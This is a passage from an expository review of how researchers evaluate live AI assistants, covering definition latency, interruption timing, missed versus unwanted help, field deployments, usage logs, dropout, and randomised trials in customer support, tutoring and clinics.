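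Speed didn't matter with recordings, so the researchers could also use GPT-4o, the more accurate of two models they considered. For a live meeting, they switched to the faster but weaker GPT-4o-mini. The definitions that raised viewers' confidence during the experiment were therefore probably better than those people would have received in a meeting at the time.

Short assigned tasks leave out personal stakes and other people. Participants lose nothing if they misunderstand a recorded talk, but in a meeting they might have to answer a question about it or act on what the speaker said. They also can't ask the speaker in a recording to explain, although the professionals in ParseJargon's diary study found asking much more helpful than waiting for an explanation. An assistant can look more valuable when people can't ask the speaker.

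### The time budget of one definition

Suppose a speaker in a live meeting uses an unfamiliar term, and the assistant shows a 20-word definition. The table gives a rough estimate of how long the help takes.

| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software turns the speech into text | 1.0 | Assumption |
| The model finds the term and defines it | 1.6 | Median in ParseJargon's 2026 test |
| The listener notices the definition | 0.5 | Assumption |
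| The listener reads it | 5.0 | About four words per second |
| The listener picks up the talk again | 1.0 | Assumption |
| Total | 9.1 | |

In ParseJargon's test, a definition typically arrived about 2.5 seconds before the caption containing the term disappeared. Listeners need 5.5 seconds to notice and read the definition, so by the time they finish, the caption is gone and the speaker is saying something else.

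The researchers also measured only part of the delay. They started timing when the caption was ready, so they did not count the time speech recognition took. They did not measure how long the listener's computer took to display the result, and they ran the test over a very fast internet connection.

Developers of live interpreting tools have measured more of the steps that add to the delay. *Growing One's AI Tools* (2026) reports delays from four working sessions, including the time the software takes to confirm that someone has stopped speaking, recognize the speech and translate it. The median delay was between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds. In the slowest session, about 16% of translations took more than three seconds.

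Another tool, described in *The interpreter as developer* (2026), appears faster, with a median delay of 0.94 seconds over 971 utterances, but that figure covers only translation, not speech recognition or display. One translation took 46 seconds because the model had just started up, a delay that the median doesn't show but an interpreter waiting for the sentence would notice.

Faster computers can't remove all of the delay, because software sometimes needs more of a sentence before it can identify what would help. According to *Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools* (2022), interpreters who receive a suggestion too late may be unable to use it, or may use it but interpret less fluently or accurately. The paper notes that little was known about how much delay interpreters can tolerate.

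StopGap's prepared cards removed the first two steps in the table, which take 2.6 of the 9.1 seconds, but the listener still had to do the remaining steps. Each card stayed up for at least five seconds, long enough to notice it and read about 18 words. Song and colleagues later gave ParseJargon a seven-second minimum, which allows about 26 words.

A longer minimum display time delays the next definition. If a speaker uses three technical terms in one sentence, StopGap shows the third card about ten seconds after the first, and a seven-second minimum would increase that wait to 14 seconds. ParseJargon reduces this delay by adding new terms to a permanent list immediately, but the listener then has to choose among several definitions while the speaker continues. Shorter definitions would help with both problems.

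### When to interrupt

Researchers studied badly timed interruptions long before language models. In *On the need for attention-aware systems* (2006), Brian Bailey, who later worked on ParseJargon, and Joseph Konstan measured how interruptions affect people's performance, errors and emotional state. The idea in their title, that software should take account of a person's attention, also underlies newer experiments on when an assistant should step in.

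*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared help on request with help after a pause. Its 66 participants worked on sliding-block puzzles in which the aim is to clear a path for a red car. A third had no assistant, a third could press a button for help, and the rest got help automatically once they had been inactive for a time they had chosen before the puzzle. In both assisted groups, the assistant made the next few moves of the shortest solution, so the help differed in timing but not in quality.

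Participants started each puzzle with $3, lost one cent per second and paid five cents for each move by the assistant. They received their average remaining budget as a bonus. This gave them a reason to work quickly and to think about whether help was worth the price.

All three groups got about equally far with the puzzles. People without an assistant had significantly more money left than those with the timer (p = 0.049), so the help cost more than it saved.

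The evidence that people prefer the timer is weak. The timer group rated the assistant's helpfulness at an average of 5.0 out of 7, and the button group rated it at 4.1, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.097). It became significant when the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used (p = 0.028) or how far they had got (p = 0.039). Those adjustments are questionable because the button or timer may have affected both. The researchers also made 15 adjusted comparisons across five kinds of rating, and four of the comparisons were significant.

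In the button group, the typical pause before a request was longer than about 92% of the same person's other pauses in that puzzle, so a long pause was a fairly good sign that somebody was stuck. But the timer group waited longer for help, an average of 7.3 seconds compared with 4.7 in the button group, which suggests that people found it hard to choose the right delay in advance.

A pause would probably be a less reliable signal at work than in the puzzle study. The puzzle participants were losing money every second, so they had little reason to stop unless they were thinking. A programmer who stops typing for ten seconds may be stuck, but may also be reading a message or talking to a colleague.

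Timing matters more when people have only a short time to act. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, had 114 people supervise four simulated drones. Participants watched a grid of 24 changing numbers and clicked on any that became critical, such as a low battery level. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. A briefing beforehand told participants about some of them.

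All participants had a voice assistant. For 56 of them, it announced each problem in full and in order ("drone 3, battery low") until its speaking time ran out, and then only beeped. The other 58 had an assistant that took the briefing into account. If the listener already had reason to expect a problem with drone 3, it said only "battery low", which left more time for problems the briefing had not mentioned.

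People caught 85.8% of the problems when using the second assistant, compared with 78.5% when using the first. Almost all of the benefit came in scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems (86.0% against 74.5%). When the briefing had covered most of them, the difference was small and not significant.

A full alert took 2.8 seconds on average to announce, and a shortened one took 1.7. After a shortened alert ended, people took about 0.6 seconds longer to find the right number because they had to work out which drone it referred to. Measured from the start of the alert, they still clicked about half a second sooner. Shortening the alerts reduced accuracy only slightly, with people finding a correct number after 95.3% of the shortened alerts and 97.9% of the full ones.

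The difference was largest for problems that arose late in a scene. People caught 47.3% of these with the first assistant, which had no speaking time left by then and announced none of them. They caught 89.5% with the second assistant, which announced 83.2%.

The study supports choosing alerts carefully, but it can't show how much either assistant helped, because nobody worked without one. The assistants also differed in which problems they announced, when, and in what words, so Das and colleagues can't attribute the benefit to the shorter wording alone. The second assistant could rely on a briefing written by the researchers, whereas a meeting assistant has to infer what each listener knows. ParseJargon's experiment showed how much a one-sentence profile can leave out.

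### Missed help and unwanted help

As in the contest for wearable assistants, researchers need to measure missed help (someone needed it but did not get it) separately from unwanted help (the assistant gave it when nobody needed it).

Suppose a talk contains 60 technical terms, and a listener needs definitions of ten of them.

| | Cautious assistant | Eager assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions shown | 8 | 25 |
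| Needed definitions shown | 7 | 10 |
| Missed help, as a share of needed definitions | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Unwanted help, as a share of definitions shown | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

A single accuracy score would be misleading here. The cautious assistant makes the right decision on 56 of the 60 terms (93%) and the eager one on 45 (75%). But an assistant that never shows anything is right on 50 (83%), so it scores higher than the eager one even though it helps nobody.

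Which assistant is better depends on how much each kind of error harms the listener. The cautious one misses three more terms but shows 14 fewer unwanted definitions, so it is better unless missing a term is more than 14/3, or about 4.7, times as harmful as seeing an unwanted definition. Missing a warning about a drone could easily be that harmful, but missing most terms in a weekly meeting probably isn't. The harm from each error also changes with the number of errors, since a listener may ignore one unwanted card but stop looking at the sidebar after 15.

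Missed help is much harder to measure, and Song and colleagues give no direct figure for it. But viewers found about a quarter fewer definitions helpful with the personalised version of ParseJargon than with the generic one. If viewers needed about the same help in both conditions, the personalised version missed at least a quarter of the useful terms.

In the drone study, the researchers created the problems themselves, so they could count both errors. With the first assistant, 29.9% of problems appeared in neither the briefing nor an alert, compared with 2.9% with the second. Of the first assistant's fully worded alerts, 24.5% named a problem the participant had already dealt with, compared with 6.2% of the second's. Making an assistant more or less talkative usually reduces one error and increases the other, but better information about what the user knows can reduce both.

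### Do setting and motive change the results?

In *Feeling the Stakes*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more realistic room changes how people behave. Participants judged whether a computer had correctly aligned an image of a vertebra with an X-ray, as a surgeon might before inserting a needle. Everyone practised on six cases in an office. Half then did six more there, and the other half did six in a mock operating room, where a robot arm imitated inserting the needle into a dummy whenever a participant accepted an alignment. Participants in the office saw only a message on the screen.

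| Measure | Office | Mock operating room | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 70% | 73% | 0.66 |
| Average clicks | 5.5 | 11.0 | 0.022 |
| Perceived impact of decisions (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.006 |
| Rise in workload score since practice | 7.6 | 16.6 | 0.030 |

People in the mock operating room clicked about twice as often, felt that their decisions mattered more and reported a larger rise in workload, but were not clearly more accurate. An office study might therefore measure accuracy well and still underestimate how demanding the work is.

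The evidence is thin, however, because the analysis covered only nine people per group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, calculated from the published averages, runs from about −14 to +20 percentage points, so the room could have had a large effect on accuracy too. Cho and colleagues made 12 comparisons, and none would remain significant after a Holm-Bonferroni correction for all 12. They also excluded three people who misdescribed the setting they had been in, which may have made the rooms' effects look larger. The participants came from a university's local population, so the study can't show how surgeons would react.

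Researchers can also raise the stakes with money or a time limit. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time.

Each person judged eight reviews under each of three kinds of pressure. In one condition, they earned 50 cents for every correct answer. In another, they also lost 80 cents for every wrong one. In the third, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. About a third of participants saw only the advice, a third also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and a third saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

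Haduong and Smith counted how often people corrected a wrong answer after good advice, and how often they kept a right answer despite bad advice. Among those who saw ChatGPT's explanations, the time limit significantly reduced both. People took about 20 seconds per review with the limit and 30 without it, so they rushed more than the limit required.

The researchers expected the threat of losing money to make people use the advice more carefully, but its effects were mixed. With ChatGPT's explanations, for instance, the threat made people about 8% less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong.

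ChatGPT's explanations produced the highest accuracy overall, but people given them used the advice less well when in a hurry. Results from a study without a time limit could therefore lead people to use these explanations in work that leaves too little time to read them properly. This matters for live help because a listener in a meeting is nearly always short of time.

The pressure experiment is closely related to a broader argument in Haduong's doctoral thesis, *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions* (2025). Haduong argues that people behave more realistically when they are absorbed in a task and want to do it well. Researchers can often achieve this with simple changes to the setting, subject or incentives. For research on teamwork, Haduong built software that generates tower-defence games, in which players manage limited resources.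 Haduong chose these games partly because people enjoy playing them. For a study of the risks of AI assistants that answer questions about written procedures, Haduong recruited people who already knew such documents.

Enjoyment and small bonuses are still imperfect substitutes for the motives people have at work. Someone may concentrate hard on a game but ignore a definition in a meeting because they don't want colleagues to see them reading. Researchers testing a jargon explainer could imitate these motives more closely by telling viewers that they will discuss the talk with its speaker afterwards. Viewers would then have a social reason to understand the talk, and everyone could still watch the same recording.

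### The case for simplifying

A simple experiment can isolate a cause. If people understand a live meeting poorly with an assistant, the definitions may be bad or late, the captions may be wrong, or the listeners may not care about the subject. With recorded talks and checked definitions, researchers can rule out most of these explanations. For a similar reason, the drone display had no colours or highlighting. Participants could find a problem only by reading the numbers or understanding an alert, so a flashing light could not explain their success.

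Simplifying also saves effort on tools that don't work. If instant, accurate definitions don't help people follow a talk, slower definitions with mistakes probably won't either, so the developers can change the design before they ask a whole company to install the tool. But the study has to be precise enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit, and StopGap's quiz was not.

This argument works better for technical problems than for motives. Removing errors and delays nearly always makes an assistant look better, so a clear failure without them is evidence against the assistant. But removing personal stakes can make it look better or worse. People with nothing to lose may ignore definitions they would read eagerly before an important decision, or they may explore an assistant they would find too distracting at work. An assistant that fails with indifferent participants may therefore be worth testing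 again with people who need to understand the talk.

Researchers can add one difficulty at a time and still keep most of the control a laboratory gives them. For example, they could show the same definitions immediately to some viewers, three seconds late to others and six seconds late to the rest. If understanding fell sharply between three and six seconds, developers would know how fast the assistant has to be. A second experiment could compare the original captions, including their mistakes, with corrected ones.

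## Short deployments in people's own work

In a *field deployment*, people use an assistant in their own work or daily life, where the difficulties that laboratory researchers can add one at a time occur together. They do tasks that matter to them, and they can ignore the assistant whenever they like. If the deployment lasts more than a day or two, they also use it often enough to get past their first impressions.

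Results from short deployments are usually harder to interpret than laboratory results. Many deployments have no baseline, because everyone has the assistant the whole time. Tasks also differ from person to person and from day to day, so people may do well in a given week because their work was easier rather than because the assistant helped. Objective tests are difficult too, because researchers can't prepare a comprehension quiz before a meeting takes place. Most researchers rely on questionnaires, interviews and logs of what people clicked.

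### ParseJargon in a live meeting

After their experiment with recorded talks, Song and colleagues tried ParseJargon in one regular weekly meeting of a research team at the same company. The team's ten members (a director, six senior researchers and three junior ones) installed it in their web browsers and wrote short profiles of themselves beforehand. The meeting lasted about 45 minutes, and each junior researcher presented for ten minutes and took questions for five.

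In the deployment, unlike in the laboratory, ParseJargon ran on the faster but weaker GPT-4o-mini, and nobody corrected the captions. The researchers had also lengthened the display time and added a permanent glossary after the experiment. The talks contained less unfamiliar jargon than those in the laboratory, because the team already knew much of each other's work.

| Rating after the meeting (1 to 5) | Average | Standard deviation |
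|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 4.3 | 0.82 |
| Integration of features | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Willingness to use it often | 3.9 | 1.10 |
| Improvement in comprehension | 3.9 | 1.37 |
| Improvement in engagement | 3.6 | 1.35 |
| Improvement in perceived value of colleagues' work | 4.0 | 1.05 |

People agreed that ParseJargon was easy to use but disagreed about whether it helped. Two participants gave low ratings for its effectiveness because it often chose the wrong terms. One said it "provided no real new information", and the other thought it would be "tremendously helpful" if it worked properly. If only these two rated the improvement in comprehension below 3, just one set of ratings fits the published average of 3.9 and standard deviation: four 5s, four 4s, one 2 and one 1. In that case, eight people were satisfied and ParseJargon hardly worked for the other two.

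Song and colleagues blame the errors on faulty captions, the weaker model and the shortage of jargon. All three explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from the meeting which mattered most because all three conditions changed together. The researchers also point to company vocabulary. A language model might explain "TSU" as Texas Southern University when the speaker means the Technology Strategy Unit. A general-purpose model may therefore be least reliable on the terms people most need explained, since seven of the 16 professionals in the earlier diary study had said that terms like these were hard to look up.

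The 3.9 for comprehension in the meeting and the 4.29 from the laboratory measure different things, so the lower score does not show that ParseJargon helped less in the meeting. Viewers in the laboratory rated how confident they felt about a talk they had just watched, and the researchers compared this with ratings of talks without definitions. People in the meeting first named their usual way of dealing with unfamiliar terms, such as waiting for an explanation or searching the web, and then rated how much ParseJargon had improved their comprehension compared with that.

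Each participant therefore made the comparison from memory, and the baseline varied from person to person. The laboratory question also measures level of understanding, whereas the meeting question measures a change in it. Someone who understood everything anyway could reasonably answer 5 in the laboratory and 1 after the meeting.

The workload ratings for ParseJargon have no baseline. Mental demand averaged 4.8 on a 21-point scale, and the other four reported scales averaged between 2.3 and 5.3. StopGap's viewers rated mental demand at about 14 on a similar scale, but they were watching talks on cell biology rather than a familiar team's weekly update. The low ratings could mean that the tool adds no effort, or that it adds some effort to a very easy meeting. The team could have spent a few minutes filling in the same questionnaire after a meeting without ParseJargon.

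### Five days in a code editor

Kuo and colleagues observed people for longer and recorded what they did. Their assistant, built into an editor made by the software company JetBrains, offered suggestions after the developer committed code, gave the editor's AI an unclear instruction, or rejected one of the AI's edits. The participants came from JetBrains' own research panel and already used its AI tools, so they were probably more receptive than most programmers.

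The assistant made 229 offers over five days of use. Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that followed a commit and 46% of the 35 that followed an unclear instruction. They opened 31% of the 39 offers that followed a rejected edit and actively dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

These results fit the laboratory evidence that people accept interruptions more readily at a natural break. However, the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work. When it offered more help after a rejected edit, it had just got something wrong, so developers might have dismissed that offer regardless of timing.

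The 56-second difference in interpretation time also has more than one explanation. The researchers timed each suggestion from when it appeared until the developer accepted or copied it, so the averages leave out suggestions that nobody used. Of the 50 responses developers requested, 42% were code examples, which the developers had to adapt themselves. Only 15% of the 33 proactive suggestions were examples, and most of the others were changes the editor could apply directly. Proactive suggestions may have been quicker to deal with because they needed less adapting.

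The p-value of 0.0016 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the significance test is meant for matched pairs, such as two times from the same person. The researchers had more requested responses than proactive ones, so they randomly sampled 33 of each, and random sampling does not pair times from the same developer.

Throughout the week, developers opened the offers made after commits at a similar rate. The offers made after rejected edits remained unpopular, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't fully explain their poor reception. But the number of computers on which the assistant was active fell from 18 to 8 by the fifth day, so the steady rate could hide a loss of interest among the developers who remained. Suppose half of the developers open 70% of offers and the other half open 30%. If the less interested half leaves, the overall rate should rise from 50% to 70%. If it stays at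 50%, the remaining developers have lost interest.

Eight of the 18 participants kept using the assistant after the required five days, which is better evidence of its appeal than people saying in an interview that they would use it. The final survey is harder to interpret. Of the 15 people who completed it, 66% said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% found the suggestions reliable. The logs were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether the people who felt faster had used the assistant more. To protect participants' privacy, they collected no code, so they couldn't measure whether code quality improved.

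### Video meetings and smart glasses

In *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings*, Chow, Rutishauser and colleagues (2025) tested their software, Novecs, which uses a webcam to detect smiling, nodding, gaze and posture. A sidebar shows, for instance, how many minutes have passed since the user last smiled. Participants first ran Novecs without feedback for at least five of their own meetings as a baseline, then with feedback for at least ten more.

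Of the 18 people who finished, 13 said Novecs had made them more aware of their body language. But they did not become noticeably happier with how they came across. Their average satisfaction with their body language was 3.46 out of 5 before the feedback began and 3.43 afterwards. People can become more aware without becoming more satisfied, since they may notice habits they dislike. Everyone had the period without feedback first, so any change could also have come from the passage of time.

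Participants checked a sample of images of themselves, some deliberately difficult, and found that the Novecs software had classified 74% correctly. Despite the errors, 15 of the 17 people who gave a clear answer said they would consider using something similar in future.

The deployment also showed when such feedback is useful, which would be hard to learn from a single laboratory task. Twelve participants found it most useful in small or medium-sized groups. In one-to-one meetings they were too busy talking to look at the sidebar, and in very large ones nobody was watching them. One participant admitted smiling and nodding more to keep the counter low, even when it felt unnatural. Logs would record this as a response to the feedback, but the researchers did not ask the other people in the meetings whether the extra smiling and nodding made a better impression.

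Researchers sometimes test smart glasses on themselves. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from StopGap's, connected a pair of Ray-Ban glasses to an AI agent that can search the web, handle email and shop online. The wearer might look at a product and ask the agent to add it to a shopping cart. All four participants were co-authors. The researchers give sensible reasons for this: the agent needed access to private email and calendars, and they did not want to impose the camera's privacy concerns on outsiders.

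The four authors made 555 spoken requests over 55 person-days of use, or about ten per person per day. The most common requests were to look things up (30%), shop (19%) and save information (16%). The typical response took 12.2 seconds, but the authors found the wait less stressful than on a phone because they could keep walking or cooking. Delay may therefore matter less when someone is running an errand than when a listener needs a definition before the next sentence.

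These figures help show what an always-available assistant might do, but they can't show how much other people would use one. The authors knew how to work around the system's faults and had a professional interest in its success. The average of ten requests also covers only days when somebody used the glasses.

The deployment revealed less about accuracy than the team's laboratory study, which had 12 outside participants. In the laboratory, participants using the glasses succeeded in only 58% of attempts to make a note from a printed receipt, largely because the camera had trouble with small print. In daily life, the agent failed to respond to just 2% of requests, but it did not necessarily complete the others correctly. The wearers sometimes couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had failed, and they checked important emails and purchases on a screen.

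*AiGet* (Cai, Chen and Janaka, 2025) also combined laboratory tests with several days of real use. Its glasses give the wearer facts about things they pass on a walk or in a shop. They are partly meant to make the outing more enjoyable, which is hard to judge when a researcher has chosen the route.

### What usage logs measure

Logs can show how often people open, dismiss or accept help, whether they switch the assistant off, and whether they still use it weeks later. This information is easy to collect and doesn't depend on participants' memory or politeness. But it doesn't measure what people gain from the assistant.

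Companies often track the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that users accept. *AIDev* (2026) cites earlier research by Ziegler and colleagues in which this rate predicted programmers' perceived productivity better than simple measures of output did. That makes it a reasonable measure of satisfaction but not of speed, because developers can misjudge how fast they work, as they did in METR's first trial.

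*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that suggestions were accepted more often by developers and in projects with a history of accepting them. Two people can therefore respond differently to equally good suggestions.

The acceptance rate can rise even if nobody accepts more suggestions. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, tested a filter that holds back suggestions when it predicts, from typing and other activity, that the programmer would ignore them. Over four months, acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. If a filter removed 35 of every 100 suggestions, all of which people would have ignored, the same 18.4 accepted suggestions would be out of 65, and the rate would rise to 28.3%. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but the higher rate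 does not mean that the remaining suggestions got better.

Measures of output have a similar problem. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said that AI tools had made them more productive. In editor logs, the number of characters typed grew by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. The extra typing may have produced more useful software or only longer code.

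A dismissal is just as ambiguous. While building their assistant, Kuo and colleagues found that developers often rejected suggestions because they were moving on to another task, not because they disapproved. Some use of live help doesn't appear in logs. ParseJargon shows definitions automatically, so a listener can read every one without clicking anything.

In *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026), a planning assistant started a conversation with each of 12 graduate students every morning and evening for 14 days. The researchers collected 336 conversations, the number expected if nobody missed any. But participants sometimes resisted the assistant's suggestions or disengaged during a conversation, which the number of conversations doesn't show.

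Continued use after a study is more convincing, especially if people have to open the assistant themselves. If it starts automatically, they may simply not have bothered to remove it. Use can also fall for good reasons. For example, a new employee who has learned the team's vocabulary needs fewer definitions.

### Novelty and dropout

Researchers need repeated sessions to find out whether first-session enthusiasm lasts. *It Became My Buddy, But I'm Not Afraid to Disagree* (Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 professionals over five sessions in three weeks as they looked for problems in videos of people using software. The researchers chose the videos, so this was not a field deployment, but each participant spent over six hours with the tool.

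Participants worked with two AI assistants, one of which gave more and better suggestions. They did not know how the assistants differed, and in the first session they rated the two as almost equally expert. From the second session on, they rated the weaker one lower. A typical one-session study would not have shown this difference in ratings.

They also became more selective, ignoring 8.0% of suggestions in the first session and between 13.3% and 17.8% in the next three. Ratings of trust and efficiency dipped in the second session, when people started to notice mistakes, and recovered in the third. The recovery may reflect a better understanding of what the assistants could do, or complacency. By the fifth session, about two-thirds of participants were going through videos with hardly a pause, accepting or editing suggestions as they appeared. One said they no longer double-checked the better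 assistant.

Users' enthusiasm doesn't always fade. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, whichever version they had. So researchers can't correct for novelty by subtracting a fixed amount from first-day ratings. They have to measure again later, and a deployment of a week or two may be too short for novelty to wear off.

Longer studies lose more people, and those who stay may be the ones who like the assistant. Chow and colleagues recruited 30 people for their study of video meetings, but 12 dropped out. They said they were too busy, had too few suitable meetings or had technical problems, so they may not have disliked the feedback. The 13 people who reported greater awareness are 72% of the 18 who finished, but 43% of the 30 who started. If all 12 dropouts had also become more aware, the share of those who started would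 be 83%.

Dropout affected a study of doctors even more. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors and four medical students to use a medical question-answering assistant during five days of their normal work. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes it, and the study had no control group. Participants rated the time the assistant saved them 4.26 out of 5 on the first day and 4.33 on the fifth, but the number of people giving ratings fell from 27 to 12. Among the ten who answered every day, the ratings did not change significantly.

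At the end of the study, the researchers asked people how likely they were to recommend the assistant, on a scale from 0 to 10. They calculated the Net Promoter Score, which is the percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 0 to 6. Thirteen of the 16 people who replied gave a 9 or 10 and nobody gave less than 7, so the score was 81.2, which is very high. Another 13 people did not reply. If they had all answered 7 or 8, the score would have been 44.8, and if they had all answered 6 or less, it would have been zero. A one-question message to the people who had stopped responding might have narrowed that range.

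## Field trials that measure results

Ratings and usage logs can show that people like an assistant, but finding out whether it improves their work usually takes a field trial. Researchers give live help to some workers or sites during normal work and withhold it from others. They compare results that matter to people outside the study, such as whether a pupil learned the lesson or a patient recovered.

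### Deciding who gets the assistant

In most of these trials, one person uses the assistant and another is supposed to benefit, as when a tutor gets advice on how to help a pupil. Researchers could randomly decide whether to turn the assistant on for each lesson or visit, as METR did for developers' tasks. But a clinician who learns something from an alert in the morning will remember it in the afternoon, when the assistant is off.

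In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues therefore randomised clinicians instead of patients. In this design, called *cluster randomisation*, all of a clinician's patients belong to the same group. It requires more patients than randomising them individually, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. If each clinician treats m patients and the correlation between their results is r, the sample has to be 1 + (m − 1) × r times as large. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a factor of 1.5, which implies a correlation of only about 0.006, because even a tiny correlation has a large effect on sample size when clusters are large.

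Colleagues can also learn from one another. In an earlier study at the same clinics, a clinician who had the assistant reported that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Randomising whole clinics would have reduced this problem, but there were only 16 clinics and they served different populations, so chance could easily have made the two groups unequal.

Employers often prefer to introduce a tool in stages until everyone has it. Researchers can compare workers who already have the tool with those still waiting. Suppose one team gets it in January and another in March. If the first team's output rises by 12% in February and the second team's by 5%, perhaps because the work was easier that month, the estimated benefit is 7 percentage points. The comparison works best if the employer chooses the order at random, because if the keenest team goes first, it might have improved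 faster anyway.

### The chain from help to result

Live help benefits people only if the assistant shows something relevant, the worker uses it, the worker's action improves, and the better action changes the result.

Suppose 10,000 patients visit a group of clinics, and 1,000 of them would get the wrong treatment without help.

| Link | Patients |
|---|---|
| Would get the wrong treatment without help | 1,000 |
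| The assistant shows a relevant alert | 600 |
| The clinician acts on it | 300 |
| The new treatment is right | 240 |
| The correction prevents a bad outcome | 12 |

The assistant cuts wrong treatments by about a quarter, from 10% of visits to 7.6%. But in this example only one wrong treatment in 20 leads to a bad outcome, because most of these patients would recover anyway. If 200 patients would have had a bad outcome for any reason without the assistant, 188 would have one with it, a reduction of 6%.

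A trial would need about 4,400 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in wrong treatments, and about 415,000 for the same chance of detecting the fall in bad outcomes, before allowing for clusters. Researchers therefore often rely on *process measures*, such as the number of errors, instead of *final results*, such as patients' health. A process measure is a reasonable substitute if there is good evidence that improving it improves the final result.

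Researchers normally compare everyone who was offered the assistant with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. This *intention-to-treat* analysis measures the effect of access. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because weaker or more motivated workers may use the assistant more. To estimate the effect of use, researchers can divide the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused. This assumes that access has no effect on people who don't use the assistant.

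### Reply suggestions for customer-support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied an assistant that a company introduced in stages to its customer-support agents. In data from 5,172 agents, access to the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled worked slightly faster but slightly less well.

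*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of 5,940 agents had an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. These agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. All the agents in the trial had less than a year's experience.

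| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer's rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Customer returns with the same problem within three days | No significant change | No significant change |

Agents used a suggestion in only 21.5% of chats, and 17.9% of agents with access never used one. This is why the effects of using suggestions are about four times as large as the effects of having access to them.

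The time savings were small. Access saved roughly three seconds on identifying a problem, which took about 36 seconds on average, and five seconds on a whole chat, which took nearly eight minutes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a larger gain in technical support for businesses, where conversations are longer and more complex. They also measured issues resolved per hour, which is different from chat length, particularly at Alibaba, where agents handle several chats at once.

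Customers rated the service more highly, though only about 15% of chats were rated. They were just as likely to come back with the same problem, which happened after 38% of chats. Still, a customer who gets a quick, clear answer has a better experience even if the refund takes just as long. A company would conclude that the assistant solved more problems if it looked only at ratings, and would miss the better experience if it looked only at repeat contacts.

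The assistant seems to have made the best agents' work worse. Among the top fifth of agents by pre-trial rating, access to the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues found that when these agents used the assistant, they spent longer on other chats before returning to the customer. They suggest that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it separately.

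### Live prompts for tutors

Tutor CoPilot is a button tutors can press during an online mathematics lesson. It reads the recent chat and offers several replies, such as a hint or a simpler question, which the tutor can edit. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested it for about seven weeks with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils from a school district in the southern United States. They randomised tutors rather than pupils because the tutors needed training and pupils worked with whichever tutor was available.

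At the end of each lesson, pupils took a short test, called an exit ticket, without the tutor's help. They passed in 66% of sessions when the tutor had access to Tutor CoPilot and in 62% when the tutor did not. Tutors with access used Tutor CoPilot in about 29% of their sessions, and the researchers estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points.

The trial also measured how tutors taught. Tutors with access to the assistant more often asked pupils to explain their thinking and gave less generic praise, such as "That's a good try!" Their pupils also did better on the exit ticket, though it measured learning only at the end of the lesson.

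Wang and colleagues originally registered the end-of-year mathematics test as their main outcome, and they found no significant effect on it. The trial could hardly have found one, because the same pupil often had a tutor with the assistant one day and a tutor without it the next, and most pupils had few or no sessions with it. The researchers estimate that a full year of access would raise test scores by 0.024 standard deviations, and that confirming such a small gain would take about 16,000 pupils. The estimated gain assumes that each extra exit ticket passed raises the later test score by as much as the past correlation between the two suggests. Some of that correlation probably exists because pupils who are improving anyway pass more exit tickets.

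Pupils of the lowest-rated tutors gained most, with a pass rate of 65% instead of 56%, but the difference in benefit between the lowest-rated and highest-rated tutors was not statistically significant in the researchers' model. Knowing whether weaker tutors benefit more would help a company decide which tutors should get the tool first.

Pupils gave almost identical ratings to lessons whether or not their tutor had access to the AI assistance, and tutors with access did not feel more effective than those without it.

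### A safety check during clinic visits

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship, treat most of the patients. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during the visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge.

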